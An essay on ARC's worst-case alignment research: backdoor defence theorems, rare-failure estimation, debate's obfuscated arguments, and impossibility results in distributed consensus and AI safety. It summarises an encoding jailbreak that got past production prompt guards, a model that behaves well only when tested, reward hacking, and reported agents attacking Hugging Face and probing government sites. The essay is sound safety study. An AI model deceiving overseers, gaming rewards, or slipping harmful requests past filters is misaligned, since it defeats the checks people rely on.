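Late in 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. ARC's announcement described its subject as an open problem central to ARC's approach to ELK. Christiano had planned to wind down the theory work by the end of that year if it wasn't making progress, but ARC carried on with a different problem.

The new problem concerns arguments weaker than proofs. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated. If *X* and *Y* have no known connection, a reasonable first guess is that the average of *XY* equals the average of *X* times the average of *Y*. Anyone who later notices a connection can use it to correct the guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a general algorithm that would take a precisely defined quantity and a list of such observations, and return a sensible estimate.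 They proposed some properties that the algorithm should have but didn't find an algorithm with all of them.

ARC's first intended use for such an algorithm was mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose researchers have an explanation, in this loose sense, of why the SmartVault's predictor keeps predicting images of a diamond during training. In ordinary cases, the explanation is that the diamond stays where it is and reflects light into the camera. If the AI later predicts the same image because a thief has rigged the camera, that explanation no longer accounts for the prediction, and the system can raise an alarm without anyone having to translate the AI's concepts into human ones.

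This restated ELK rather than solving it, and ARC has made little progress on it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is mostly "on the back burner".

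A second use, estimating the probability of rare failures, led to experiments. A trained model might do something disastrous on one input in a billion, too rarely for testers to see it. Jacob Hilton of ARC describes this problem in the talk *Low probability estimation*. In 2024 he and Gabriel Wu studied it in small language models, where the rare event was the model's choice of a particular word. They compared two ways of estimating the probability. One searches for inputs that produce the word and corrects for the bias this introduces. The other fits a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolates to the rare case. Both beat simple random testing, but the search for inputs did better. The result is partial and slightly awkward for ARC, because it plans to use explanations to cover cases where no search would find a bad input.

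### The theorems about backdoors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released its clearest results in 2024, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Xu. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a program misbehave on one special input, the trigger. A program with a backdoor resembles an AI that behaves well in training and waits for a signal that it can safely misbehave.

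The paper defines a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function *f* from some class and a distribution *D* of inputs. The referee draws a trigger *x*\* at random from *D*. The attacker then replaces *f* with another function *f*\* from the same class, such that

*f*\*(*x*\*) ≠ *f*(*x*\*) and Pr[*f*\*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ ε for a random *x* from *D*.

The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary random input or *f*\* with its trigger, and has to tell which. If some defender can do this reliably, the class is defendable. The main limit on the attacker is that it doesn't choose the trigger. If it did, it could start with an *f* that already gave a strange answer on one input and use that input as the trigger.

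The main positive theorem is that if a computer can efficiently learn a class of functions from random examples, it can also defend that class. The defender draws fresh random inputs, labels them with the function it has received, and learns a new function from those labels. If someone has installed a backdoor, the examples will almost certainly miss the few altered inputs, so the new function will resemble the original *f* and probably disagree with *f*\* on the trigger. The defender raises the alarm whenever the new function and the received one disagree on the input it was given.

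A defender with unlimited computing power can do well if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, but in general can't otherwise. Here *d* is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

The negative theorem concerns all programs that can be written as circuits of polynomial size. It assumes that certain cryptographic tools exist, above all indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and always give the same outputs. Under this assumption, the attacker can choose circuits for which no efficient defender does much better than guessing, so the theorem is a full impossibility result.

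The paper also gives a class, decision trees, for which defence is easier than any known method of learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If each test concerns a different bit and all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth *k* receives a fraction 2^(−*k*) of them. Suppose the original tree has *s* leaves. With probability at least 90%, a random trigger falls in a leaf that receives at least 1/(10*s*) of all inputs. If the trigger also fell in a shallow leaf of the altered tree, the two leaves would share many inputs, and the trees would give different answers on all of them. For small ε, the attacker isn't allowed to change that many answers. So the trigger usually has to fall in an unusually deep leaf of the altered tree, and the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf an input reaches.

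This is close to what Christiano had hoped the search in general would produce. In 2022, ARC used obfuscation as a failure story against some of the prize entries. Two years later it had a theorem based on the same idea, with exact assumptions and a definite scope. But the theorem is about attackers who deliberately scramble their programs. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything similar, so the theorem doesn't establish that developers can't detect misbehaviour in trained networks.

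The result has still influenced ARC's plans. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, analysing a finished network would be hopeless in the worst case if someone could scramble its weights in this way. ARC therefore hopes to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Christiano had wanted impossibility results to show which extra assumptions a workable method needs, and here the assumption is that researchers can observe the whole of training. ARC believes that this is necessary but has not proved that it is enough.

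### The Matching Sampling Principle

In 2025 David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC, published a sequence of posts about obstacles in its agenda, and ARC pointed its readers to them. By 2026 the agenda had changed so much that, according to ARC's overview, the posts left out much of what its researchers now consider central.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the largest change, which was a new goal. Suppose developers have a detector that flags a model's catastrophic outputs. They want to know the probability of a catastrophe on some range of inputs and train the model to minimize it. Random testing takes far too long if catastrophes are rare.

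Knowledge of the model's structure could make very small probabilities easier to estimate. In ARC's example, the detector sounds only if three separate conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If researchers can tell from the structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get about 10^−18. Estimating the probabilities separately takes roughly three million samples, whereas waiting for all three conditions to occur together would take about 10^18.

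The Matching Sampling Principle is the conjecture that an estimator which uses structure can always do at least as well as random testing. Let *M*_θ be a network with parameters θ, whose input has two parts, *c* and *x*. For every type of network there should be an estimator *G*, and for every θ an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. For every ε, the estimator should take no longer than it takes to run about 1/ε² random inputs through the network. Its error should satisfy

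E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))].

The right-hand side is the average error of a tester who runs 1/ε² random values of *x* for each *c*.

ARC's first version left out *c* and had a trivial solution, since the explanation could just state the answer. With a random *c*, the explanation would have to contain a separate answer for every possible value of *c*, and it doesn't have room for them all. ARC found this flaw itself, but AI provers exploited the same kind of mistake in carelessly worded conjectures.

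The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never extrapolates from observed behaviour to unseen behaviour. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tried. Extrapolating from those outputs would give an estimate of 1. If there are 2^*n* possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^*n* until it received an explanation of why the network keeps outputting 1. This is useful if a model might behave well only when someone is testing it.

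ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its researchers say they agree well enough in practice for the principle to guide their work, which is probably true. But the lack of a definition matters for the argument that the research pays off either way. If someone claimed to refute the principle, ARC's researchers would have to decide whether the proof had used the right notion, and outsiders couldn't check their decision against a written definition.

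Some special cases avoid this difficulty, because everyone can recognise a satisfactory algorithm. In 2025 ARC reported two algorithms for such cases. The first estimates how often a random direction lies on the positive side of each of several randomly chosen planes. The second is for random multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks with untrained weights. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, variances and higher-order correlations one layer at a time. At that stage ARC had experimental evidence and a proof sketch. By 2026, ARC counted this second algorithm among the "crown jewels" of the approach in its overview. ARC has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for these networks.

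Trained networks are harder because training creates structure that the estimator has to account for. As of 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second was trained, but hadn't solved even this case. According to the 2026 overview, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of the general problem, which is to find structure and turn it into useful advice. The overview adds that good small examples would be a huge success and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

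### Progress or a moving target

On a favourable reading, ARC has done what Christiano said early cryptographers did. In 2021 researchers had to judge for themselves whether an AI "knew" that the diamond was gone. By 2024 they could prove theorems about a related problem, and by 2025 they had a series of tasks on which anyone could compare an algorithm with random testing. The earlier failures were useful too, since the obfuscation story became a theorem and the current plan to observe training is a response to it.

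On an unfavourable reading, ARC changed the problem whenever it got stuck. It turned to heuristic arguments without having solved ELK or shown that it was impossible, and it put anomaly detection aside before anyone had stated that problem precisely. The newer problems are also further from the original one. For example, an accurate estimate for an untrained network on random inputs can't be used to tell whether a thief has the diamond.

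ARC has relaxed some of its requirements too. A solution to ELK had to need only slightly more computation than the unsafe method. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC would accept an explanation that takes as much computation to find as the network takes to train, which doubles the total. Doubling the computation may well be worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe, but it is a looser requirement than the original. Some of the guarantees are also averages over random networks or random training runs, whereas the game of builder and breaker would have required success in every plausible case.

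The central difficulty of ELK also remains. A model cleverer than the catastrophe detector could learn to produce disasters that look harmless to the detector, just as the thief's false image looks harmless to the owner. ARC believes that its research agenda can deal with this too, but its 2025 post is mostly about estimating probabilities and describes the planned approach to this difficulty only briefly, in a footnote. According to the 2026 overview, the question of what an AI should be aligned to is the most neglected part of the agenda, and any techniques for it won't be ready to test for years. In *ARC's research agenda* (2026), an outside mathematician finds the mathematics solid but its importance for safety less clear. He discloses that he had applied to a research programme with ARC and been rejected.

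Both readings are partly right because they describe different questions. When ARC has stated a question precisely, it has often found an answer, positive or negative, within a year or two. This supports Christiano's impression of theory problems, although ARC chose these questions partly because they looked manageable. The original question, whether a worst-case solution to ELK exists, has gone unanswered for almost five years. That fits the definition of a stall, but it is weak evidence that the question will never be settled, since on Bergal's curve for mathematical conjectures only about 3% are settled in so short a time.

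### An obstacle in AI debate

Research on debate offers a second test, of how to interpret an obstacle. In December 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which they had encountered in experiments with human debaters. In these debates, one debater supports an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. The opponent picks one to dispute, the first debater breaks that claim down further, and so on until the human judge can check what is left. The method works if an honest opponent can always find the false step.

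Sometimes the honest opponent can't tell which of a dishonest debater's claims is false. Suppose *N* is the product of two enormous secret primes. A quick test shows that *N* isn't prime, but nobody can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that *N* has no factor between 1 and its square root, divides that range into 1,000 smaller ones and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. The honest opponent knows this but can only guess which one, and a random guess will be wrong 99.9% of the time.

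In this example the judge could also run the quick test. In a harder debate, the honest opponent may be the only one who knows that the conclusion is false. That opponent can tell the judge there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long, sound argument. The judge then has to either distrust all long arguments or accept some flawed ones.

This looked like a basic obstacle to debate because neither a careless judge nor poor debating caused it. Barnes and Christiano had no general remedy, but they had shown only that the known forms of debate failed, not that every possible set of rules would.

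In June 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new debate rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, still breaks the main claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of having to find the mistake. The prover must then choose one of these claims and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

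In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. If the claims were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The dishonest prover can't gain by disputing any single estimate, because it can't locate the false claim either. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that an honest estimator can succeed with about as much computing power as the prover has.

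An honest prover's sound argument can now look just as weak if all 1,000 claims are true but the estimator still gives each a probability of 99.9%. Correcting one estimate to 100% makes almost no difference. The theorem therefore requires the honest prover to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. The paper doesn't prove that every true answer has such an argument.

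This partial result gives a way around the obstacle for questions with stable arguments and leaves the others open. Researchers can now ask which important questions have such arguments, a much more precise problem than the one Barnes and Christiano had in 2020.

The remedy for the obfuscated arguments problem took four and a half years. During that time, someone might reasonably have become more pessimistic about debate, but it would have been wrong to treat the problem as an impossibility result, because changing the rules of the debate could still solve it. The 2024 theorem about backdoors rules out every efficient defender as long as its cryptographic assumptions hold, so new rules for the defender can't get around it.

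## What an impossibility result would be worth

The either-way argument works only if an impossibility result is worth having. Christiano has given two reasons to think so. In 2021 he hoped that a general account of why alignment fails would show which extra assumptions a workable method needs. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that a strong enough case against a way of building AI could lead people not to build AI that way. Distributed computing provides good evidence that an impossibility result can reveal a missing assumption, but the evidence that one can make people stop building something is much weaker.

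### The consensus theorem

Distributed computing is the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages. One of its basic tasks is consensus, or getting the computers to agree on a value. Databases need consensus when several machines have each handled part of a transaction and must either all record it or all discard it.

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic method can guarantee consensus if even one computer might stop without warning. The requirements for consensus are modest. Each computer starts with a 0 or a 1. No two computers may settle on different values, and at least one must eventually settle. Both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out always choosing 0. The proof assumes that every message arrives intact and that no computer sends false ones, unlike the faulty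 computer in Lynch's ring example.

The difficulty is that the computers cannot tell whether one of them has stopped or is just very slow. Messages can take any finite time to arrive, computers can run at any speed, and they have no synchronised clocks.

Call a state of the system undecided if it could still lead to either value. The proof then has three steps:

1. Some starting state is undecided. Suppose instead that the starting values always fixed the outcome. Take a set of starting values that leads to 0 and change them one computer at a time until they lead to 1. At some point, changing a single computer's value must change the outcome. But if that computer stops before sending anything, the others never learn its value, so they must reach the same outcome either way.
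2. From any undecided state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some delay, and leave the system undecided. Otherwise there would be two states, one step apart, such that delivering the message in one commits the system to 0 and delivering it in the other commits it to 1. If the message and the step between the states involve different computers, their order makes no difference, so the system could still reach 1 after committing to 0. If they involve the same computer, the others must be able to settle on a value without it, in case it has stopped. Whatever they choose would conflict with one of the two outcomes that this computer could still bring about.
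3. The network can repeat the previous step forever, giving each computer its oldest message in turn. Every message arrives, but no computer ever settles on a value.

No computer stops in this endless run. The method fails only because it has to allow for the possibility that one has.

Fischer and colleagues noted that the methods then used to commit database transactions all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period when one slow machine could keep the rest waiting indefinitely. Their theorem implies that every such method has one.

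### Ways round the theorem

Fischer and colleagues left open the possibility of solving consensus in practice. They called for more realistic assumptions about timing and for weaker requirements, such as finishing with probability 1. They also gave a method that works if a majority of the computers are running at the start and none stops later, even though nobody knows in advance which ones are dead. So the theorem depends on a computer being able to stop partway through.

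They first presented the theorem in March 1983. By August, Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, had found a way round it by letting the computers flip coins. His method works for *N* computers as long as fewer than half of them stop. If *t* is the largest number that might stop, each round goes as follows:

- Each computer sends its current value to all the others and waits for *N* − *t* values, since it can't count on receiving more.
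- If more than *N*/2 of the computers report the same value, it proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends a blank.
- It waits for *N* − *t* of these replies. If more than *t* are proposals, it settles on the proposed value. If there is at least one, it adopts that value for the next round. If there are none, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

Two different values can't both have a majority, so all the proposals in a round agree. Once one computer settles, the rest settle on the same value by the next round. If none has settled, the coin flips will eventually give enough computers the same value. A run could still go on forever, but the probability of that is zero.

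The method can be very slow, because the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of computers. If 21 computers all flip coins, for example, the chance that every coin matches is about one in a million. Ben-Or also showed that the expected number of rounds stays constant if the number of failures is at most about the square root of the number of computers.

Other researchers kept the methods deterministic and changed the assumption about time. In 1987, Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer extended the theorem in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* by examining timing conditions separately. They found that if either message delays or the differences in speed between computers are unlimited, no such method can tolerate even one stopped computer.

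A year later, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, described two cases in which timing is neither fully predictable nor fully unpredictable. Either limits on timing exist but the designer doesn't know them, or the designer knows the limits but they hold only from some unknown moment onwards. Consensus is possible in both cases if *N* is at least 2*t* + 1, so three computers can tolerate one stopped machine and five can tolerate two. If the timing never improves, the computers may wait forever, but they never settle on different values.

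Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), asked how much the computers need to know about which of them have failed. In their model, each computer keeps a list of others that it suspects have stopped. The lists can be wrong and can keep changing forever. If a majority of the computers keep running, consensus is possible as long as two things are eventually true:

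- every stopped computer is permanently on the list of some running computer;
- at least one running computer is on no running computer's list.

Designers can usually achieve this with timeouts. Each computer regularly sends a signal that it is running, and the others add it to their lists when a signal is late. If the signal then arrives, they take the computer off their lists and wait longer for its signals in future.

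A companion paper from 1992 proved that this is also the least information needed for consensus when a majority of processes are running. Any failure detector that makes consensus possible provides enough information to build one of this kind. This result is the strongest form of the benefit Christiano hoped for, because it identifies the weakest assumption of its type that makes an otherwise impossible problem solvable. Researchers found it nine years after the impossibility theorem was announced, although they found the first way around the theorem after only five months.

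These results all follow from knowing exactly what the theorem assumes. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists another approach, giving the computers stronger ways to synchronise than the basic model allows.

### How designers responded

In 1989 Lynch described how people who built distributed systems had reacted to the theorem. One designer said "of course", because experience had led her to believe that this kind of thing couldn't be done. Lynch doubted that the designer could have said exactly what was impossible. Another group were surprised to learn that their system couldn't do what they thought it was guaranteed to do. They continued the project but made their claims about it more precise.

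Lynch thought this was typical. She wrote that most developers who learn that their task is impossible keep trying because their goals are flexible, not necessarily because they are obstinate. If they can't guarantee something absolutely, they may accept a system that does it with high enough probability. An impossibility result may then help them clarify what the system really achieves.

The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* similarly notes that, in practice, designers can make the chance of never reaching a decision as small as they like, and that real networks aren't always truly asynchronous.

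The theoretical work has also influenced real systems. The prize citation from the conference DISC (2007) credited the paper on partial synchrony with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems. Harvard's *Failure detectors*, a set of lecture notes, describes the methods of Ben-Or and of Chandra and Toueg as impractical in themselves, but says they have many of the features that Paxos and Raft, two practical consensus protocols, rely on.

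How much designers learn from an impossibility proof may depend on its form. The original proof assumed that a reliable method existed and derived a contradiction. Lynch preferred a later version, which shows that any method that works when no computer fails, and has an undecided starting state, can reach a state where one computer can settle the outcome alone. If that computer then stops, the others can't find out what it chose. Designers can learn from this version where the weak point is. An AI-written proof about alignment that no person could follow might establish an impossibility without giving designers this kind of help.

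Distributed computing is also an unusually favourable example. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) explains that impossibility results are feasible for distributed algorithms because each computer has only local information, while they are very hard to prove for ordinary algorithms. In 1989 she surveyed about a hundred impossibility proofs and traced them all to the idea that a computer behaves the same way in two situations if it observes the same things in both.

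Alignment partly fits this pattern. No rule based on the camera image alone can tell the SmartVault's owner whether the diamond is safe. But developers can also inspect the AI's internal computation, so a proof that ELK is impossible would have to show that they can't extract the answer from that computation with reasonable resources. Proving this is much more like the ordinary algorithm problems that Lynch calls very hard.

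Distributed systems and AI also differ in what happens when a guarantee fails. Designers of distributed systems could give up the guarantee of finishing and keep the guarantee of agreement, because a system that waits does relatively little harm. AI developers could try something similar by having an AI refuse to act whenever they can't be sure it is safe, but the method would be uncompetitive if the AI refused often.

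### Two theorems about AI safety

Researchers outside ARC have proved impossibility results about AI safety that are narrower than the one Christiano was looking for. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, is about the small, fast programs that developers often use to filter out dangerous requests before they reach a large language model. It proves that for some language models no efficient filter of this kind can work, because an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from harmless ones.

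The proof assumes that certain cryptographic tools exist, such as time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a long series of steps that more machines can't speed up. The attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle and makes the whole prompt look innocent. The language model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter doesn't. The paper also describes a setting where filtering the model's answers is intractable.

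A filter with as much computing power as the model might still work, although it could roughly double the cost of each answer. Developers could also use safeguards that depend on the model's internal workings. Ball and her co-authors conclude that filters outside the model aren't enough and that a safe system's judgment can't be separate from its intelligence. This advice is useful to a developer worried about malicious users, but less useful against egregious misalignment, where the unsolved problem is getting good judgment into the model.

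The theorem shows only that vulnerable models exist, not that any commercial model is one of them. But in October 2025 Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues demonstrated a practical attack on the same weakness in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*. They encoded forbidden requests in a way that the main model could decode but a lightweight filter could not, and got past the protections of several commercial chatbots, including Google's Gemini. They recommended shifting effort from blocking harmful inputs to blocking harmful outputs.

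Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) concerns the cost of reaching agreement. Suppose there are *N* agents, some human and some artificial, and *M* objectives. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for every objective are within ε of each other. Nayebi proved that in the worst case they need to exchange at least on the order of

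*M* *N*² log(1/ε)

bits, however rational they are and however much computing power they have. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

This is a lower bound on the resources needed to reach agreement. It doesn't show that agreement is impossible, and Nayebi also gives algorithms that achieve it. He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a smaller set of priorities. The bound doesn't show whether an AI with only a few objectives could be trained to pursue them honestly, which is the question worst-case alignment researchers care about most.

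Nayebi also argues that when an AI faces a vast number of possible situations and its overseers can check only a limited sample, it will inevitably do some reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the overseers wanted. He recommends that overseers focus on the situations that matter most for safety. In another paper that year, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, he proposed an agent with just five objectives in a strict order of priority.

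Both theorems provide something like Christiano's first benefit. Ball and her co-authors identify the missing resource as computing power or access to the model's internals, and Nayebi identifies the quantities developers need to reduce. Neither theorem has had an obvious effect on policy.

### Worst cases and real systems

An impossibility result about the worst case may have little bearing on the systems people build. Christiano made this point himself in 2019, when he called the loss of a perfectly scalable method "not necessarily that damning". He would want to know how close developers could still get to that ideal.

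An impossibility result for the general case can leave useful particular cases solvable. In the 1950s Henry Rice proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, except for trivial properties that all programs have or none do. Yet in 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves according to its specification. Rice's theorem did not prevent this because they needed a proof for only one program and had designed it with verification in mind.

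AI developers could get around an impossibility result by building only systems that are easier to align. The result would still help if they could use it to identify those systems. It would be worth much less if it relied on a failure scenario that nobody expected to happen. ARC's negative theorem on backdoors has this limitation, since it depends on an attacker who deliberately scrambles a program.

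A good reply to this objection is that worst-case results are more relevant to systems that search for weaknesses than to systems that only encounter them by chance. Nothing in an ordinary network selects for the one message order that prevents consensus, so designers can safely treat that order as very unlikely. But an attacker has a reason to look for the prompt that a filter misses, and an AI that searches for highly rated plans may find the plan that fools its judge. Fairoze and colleagues, for example, found attack inputs that would almost never occur by accident.

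A much more valuable result would show that ordinary training usually produces egregious misalignment. No one could dismiss it as a strange special case. But proving it would require knowing what neural networks learn, and worst-case research is meant to avoid depending on that knowledge.

### Whether a proof would make anyone stop

Christiano's second benefit assumes that people don't want to build unaligned AI. In AI Impacts' interview, he said that the clearer and stronger the case that alignment is impossible, the more people might be able to do about it. He said this would depend on how many people the evidence convinced. He might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if he thought that the problem was insoluble and that nobody would ever have better evidence than in 2019.

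He didn't expect researchers to find an argument that trial and error can't work. But he saw a spectrum between the situation in 2019 and having such an argument, and he expected researchers to be further along it if alignment was doomed. So the benefit doesn't require a complete impossibility proof, although a weaker argument would presumably convince fewer people.

Convincing most developers may not be enough. Suppose ten companies could each build a dangerous system, and a proof has a 90% chance of convincing each of them independently. The chance that it convinces all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For a 90% chance of convincing all ten, the proof would need about a 99% chance of convincing each. This calculation is too pessimistic because the companies would see the same proof and the same expert reactions, so they would tend to be convinced together. Governments could also restrict a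 company that remained unconvinced.

Competition makes companies harder to persuade. A company may accept that powerful AI is dangerous and still see a reason to build it, because it believes a less careful rival will build it anyway. An impossibility proof doesn't remove that incentive unless each company can also check that the others have stopped. But a proof could help companies that already want an agreement, because they would no longer have to argue about whether someone might soon find a safe method.

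Impossibility results are usually about things people can't build. Nobody profits from a perpetual motion machine, because it doesn't work. But an AI system that nobody can align might work very well and earn a lot of money before it did anything disastrous. The designers in Lynch's account had good reason to take the theorem seriously, because it affected whether their products would work as promised. An AI company might see no such problem in its products until it was too late.

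Christiano's two benefits also partly conflict. A result like "no method is safe unless *S* is true" gives developers a reason to look for systems where *S* is true. But a company that wants to continue then has a reason to claim that *S* is true of its own system. Lynch's observation that developers adjust their goals is encouraging for engineering, but that flexibility is a problem if the aim is to stop a dangerous project.

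The reasons reported in 2026 for pausing or slowing AI development were incidents and rapid progress, not theorems, which is a recent indication of what persuades companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported another pause in September. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry".

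This is only weak evidence about what a proof could do, because nobody had a theorem that alignment was impossible. Theoretical arguments have sometimes led to action before a disaster. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. But the main international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, came only in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Manufacturers could also replace CFCs with other chemicals, whereas AI companies would have no safe substitute that performed as well if alignment were impossible.

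An impossibility proof might have the most influence after an incident. A company that has paused its work will usually want to add safeguards and start again. A convincing argument that no safeguard of the proposed kind can work would then give its staff, competitors and regulators a specific reason to object.

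## The value of the bet when no verdict is a possible outcome

The argument that worst-case research pays off either way assumes that a method or an impossibility result will arrive while developers can still act on it. Simple arithmetic shows how much the value of the bet depends on this assumption.

Suppose a search has to produce something by a deadline *T*, after which it is too late to change how people build AI. By then researchers have found a worst-case method, found an impossibility result or found neither. Call the probabilities of these outcomes *p*_M, *p*_I and *p*_N, and their values *v*_M, *v*_I and *v*_N. The search is then worth

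*p*_M *v*_M + *p*_I *v*_I + *p*_N *v*_N − *c*,

where *c* is the cost, mainly the other work that the same people could have done.

On the strong reading of the either-way argument, the search pays off whatever happens. This is true only if *p*_N is close to zero or a stall is worth at least *c*. A search that meets neither condition can still be a good bet if a method is valuable enough and likely enough to be found.

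### A worked example

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that a worst-case method exists, which is within the 25–50% range that Christiano gave for finding one. If it exists, the half-life to discovery is 10 years, so researchers have an even chance of finding it in any ten-year period that begins without it. If no method exists, the half-life to a clear impossibility result is 40 years. Then

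*p*_M = 0.4 (1 − 2^(−*T*/10)) and *p*_I = 0.6 (1 − 2^(−*T*/40)).

After 10 years, the probability of having a method is 0.20 and that of having an impossibility result is about 0.10, which leaves about 0.70 for a stall. If the search has stalled, the chance that a method exists has fallen from 0.40 to 0.20/0.70, or about 0.28.

Suppose a method is worth 1, an impossibility result 0.3 and a stall nothing. The search is then worth about 0.23 before costs. Almost all of that comes from the chance of finding a method, and only about 0.03 from impossibility results. If the search costs 0.05, it is a good bet, but it has a 70% chance of stalling and losing the 0.05.

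The picture changes if researchers can find impossibility results as quickly as methods. With both half-lives at 10 years, the probabilities after 10 years are 0.20 for a method, 0.30 for an impossibility result and 0.50 for a stall. The chance that a method exists is still 0.40 after a stall, so the silence is no evidence either way. In general, if the half-lives are *a* years for a method and *b* years for an impossibility result, then after *T* years of silence

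odds that a method exists = starting odds × 2^(*T*/*b* − *T*/*a*).

In 2021 Christiano took the lack of any good reason for impossibility as grounds for a little more optimism, which corresponds to the *T*/*b* term in the exponent. The lack of a method is grounds for less optimism, and it counts for more if methods are usually found sooner than reasons for impossibility.

| Half-lives (method, impossibility) | Deadline | Method | Impossibility | Neither | Chance that a method exists after a stall | Value before costs |
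|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 40 years | 3 years | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 10 and 40 years | 10 years | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 10 and 40 years | 30 years | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 10 and 10 years | 3 years | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 10 and 10 years | 10 years | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

A stall eventually becomes unlikely in both versions, but its probability takes about 43 years to fall below 5% if both half-lives are 10 years, and about 143 years if one of them is 40. These half-lives are all much shorter than the 117-year half-life Bergal found for mathematical conjectures.

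Assigning more people to look for an impossibility result might shorten the wait for one. In the ten-year example, cutting the half-life for an impossibility result from 40 years to 10 adds about 0.06 to the value of the search. If those people come from the team looking for a method, the change is worthwhile only if the half-life for a method stays below about 16 years.

### Shorter deadlines

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He doesn't say when that will happen, but he writes about what ARC can do in the next few years, and he thinks it less likely than not that anyone could delay uncontrollable AI by four years.

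If the deadline is three years away, the chance of a stall in the main example rises to 0.89, and impossibility results add less than 0.01 to the value of the search. A short deadline makes both a solution and an impossibility result less likely, and it leaves very little of the benefit that was supposed to make the search worthwhile even if it found no solution.

AI systems may also shorten the half-lives. ARC is hiring an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible. If AI made the work three times as fast, three years would count as nine and the chance of a stall would fall to about 0.73. But Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimised to look good in the short term. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog likewise contrasts problems with public benchmarks, which are natural test cases for automated research, with hard-to-supervise tasks such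 as ELK. AI could therefore speed up work on ARC's precise estimation problems much more than work on the original question.

A fixed half-life is also a strong assumption, because it means that a solvable problem never looks any harder, however long people have failed to solve it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different rule for problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. Suppose a solution could take anywhere from *x* to *y* units of effort. The chance of finding it with *z* units is then roughly

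ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

so each doubling of the total effort adds the same chance of success.

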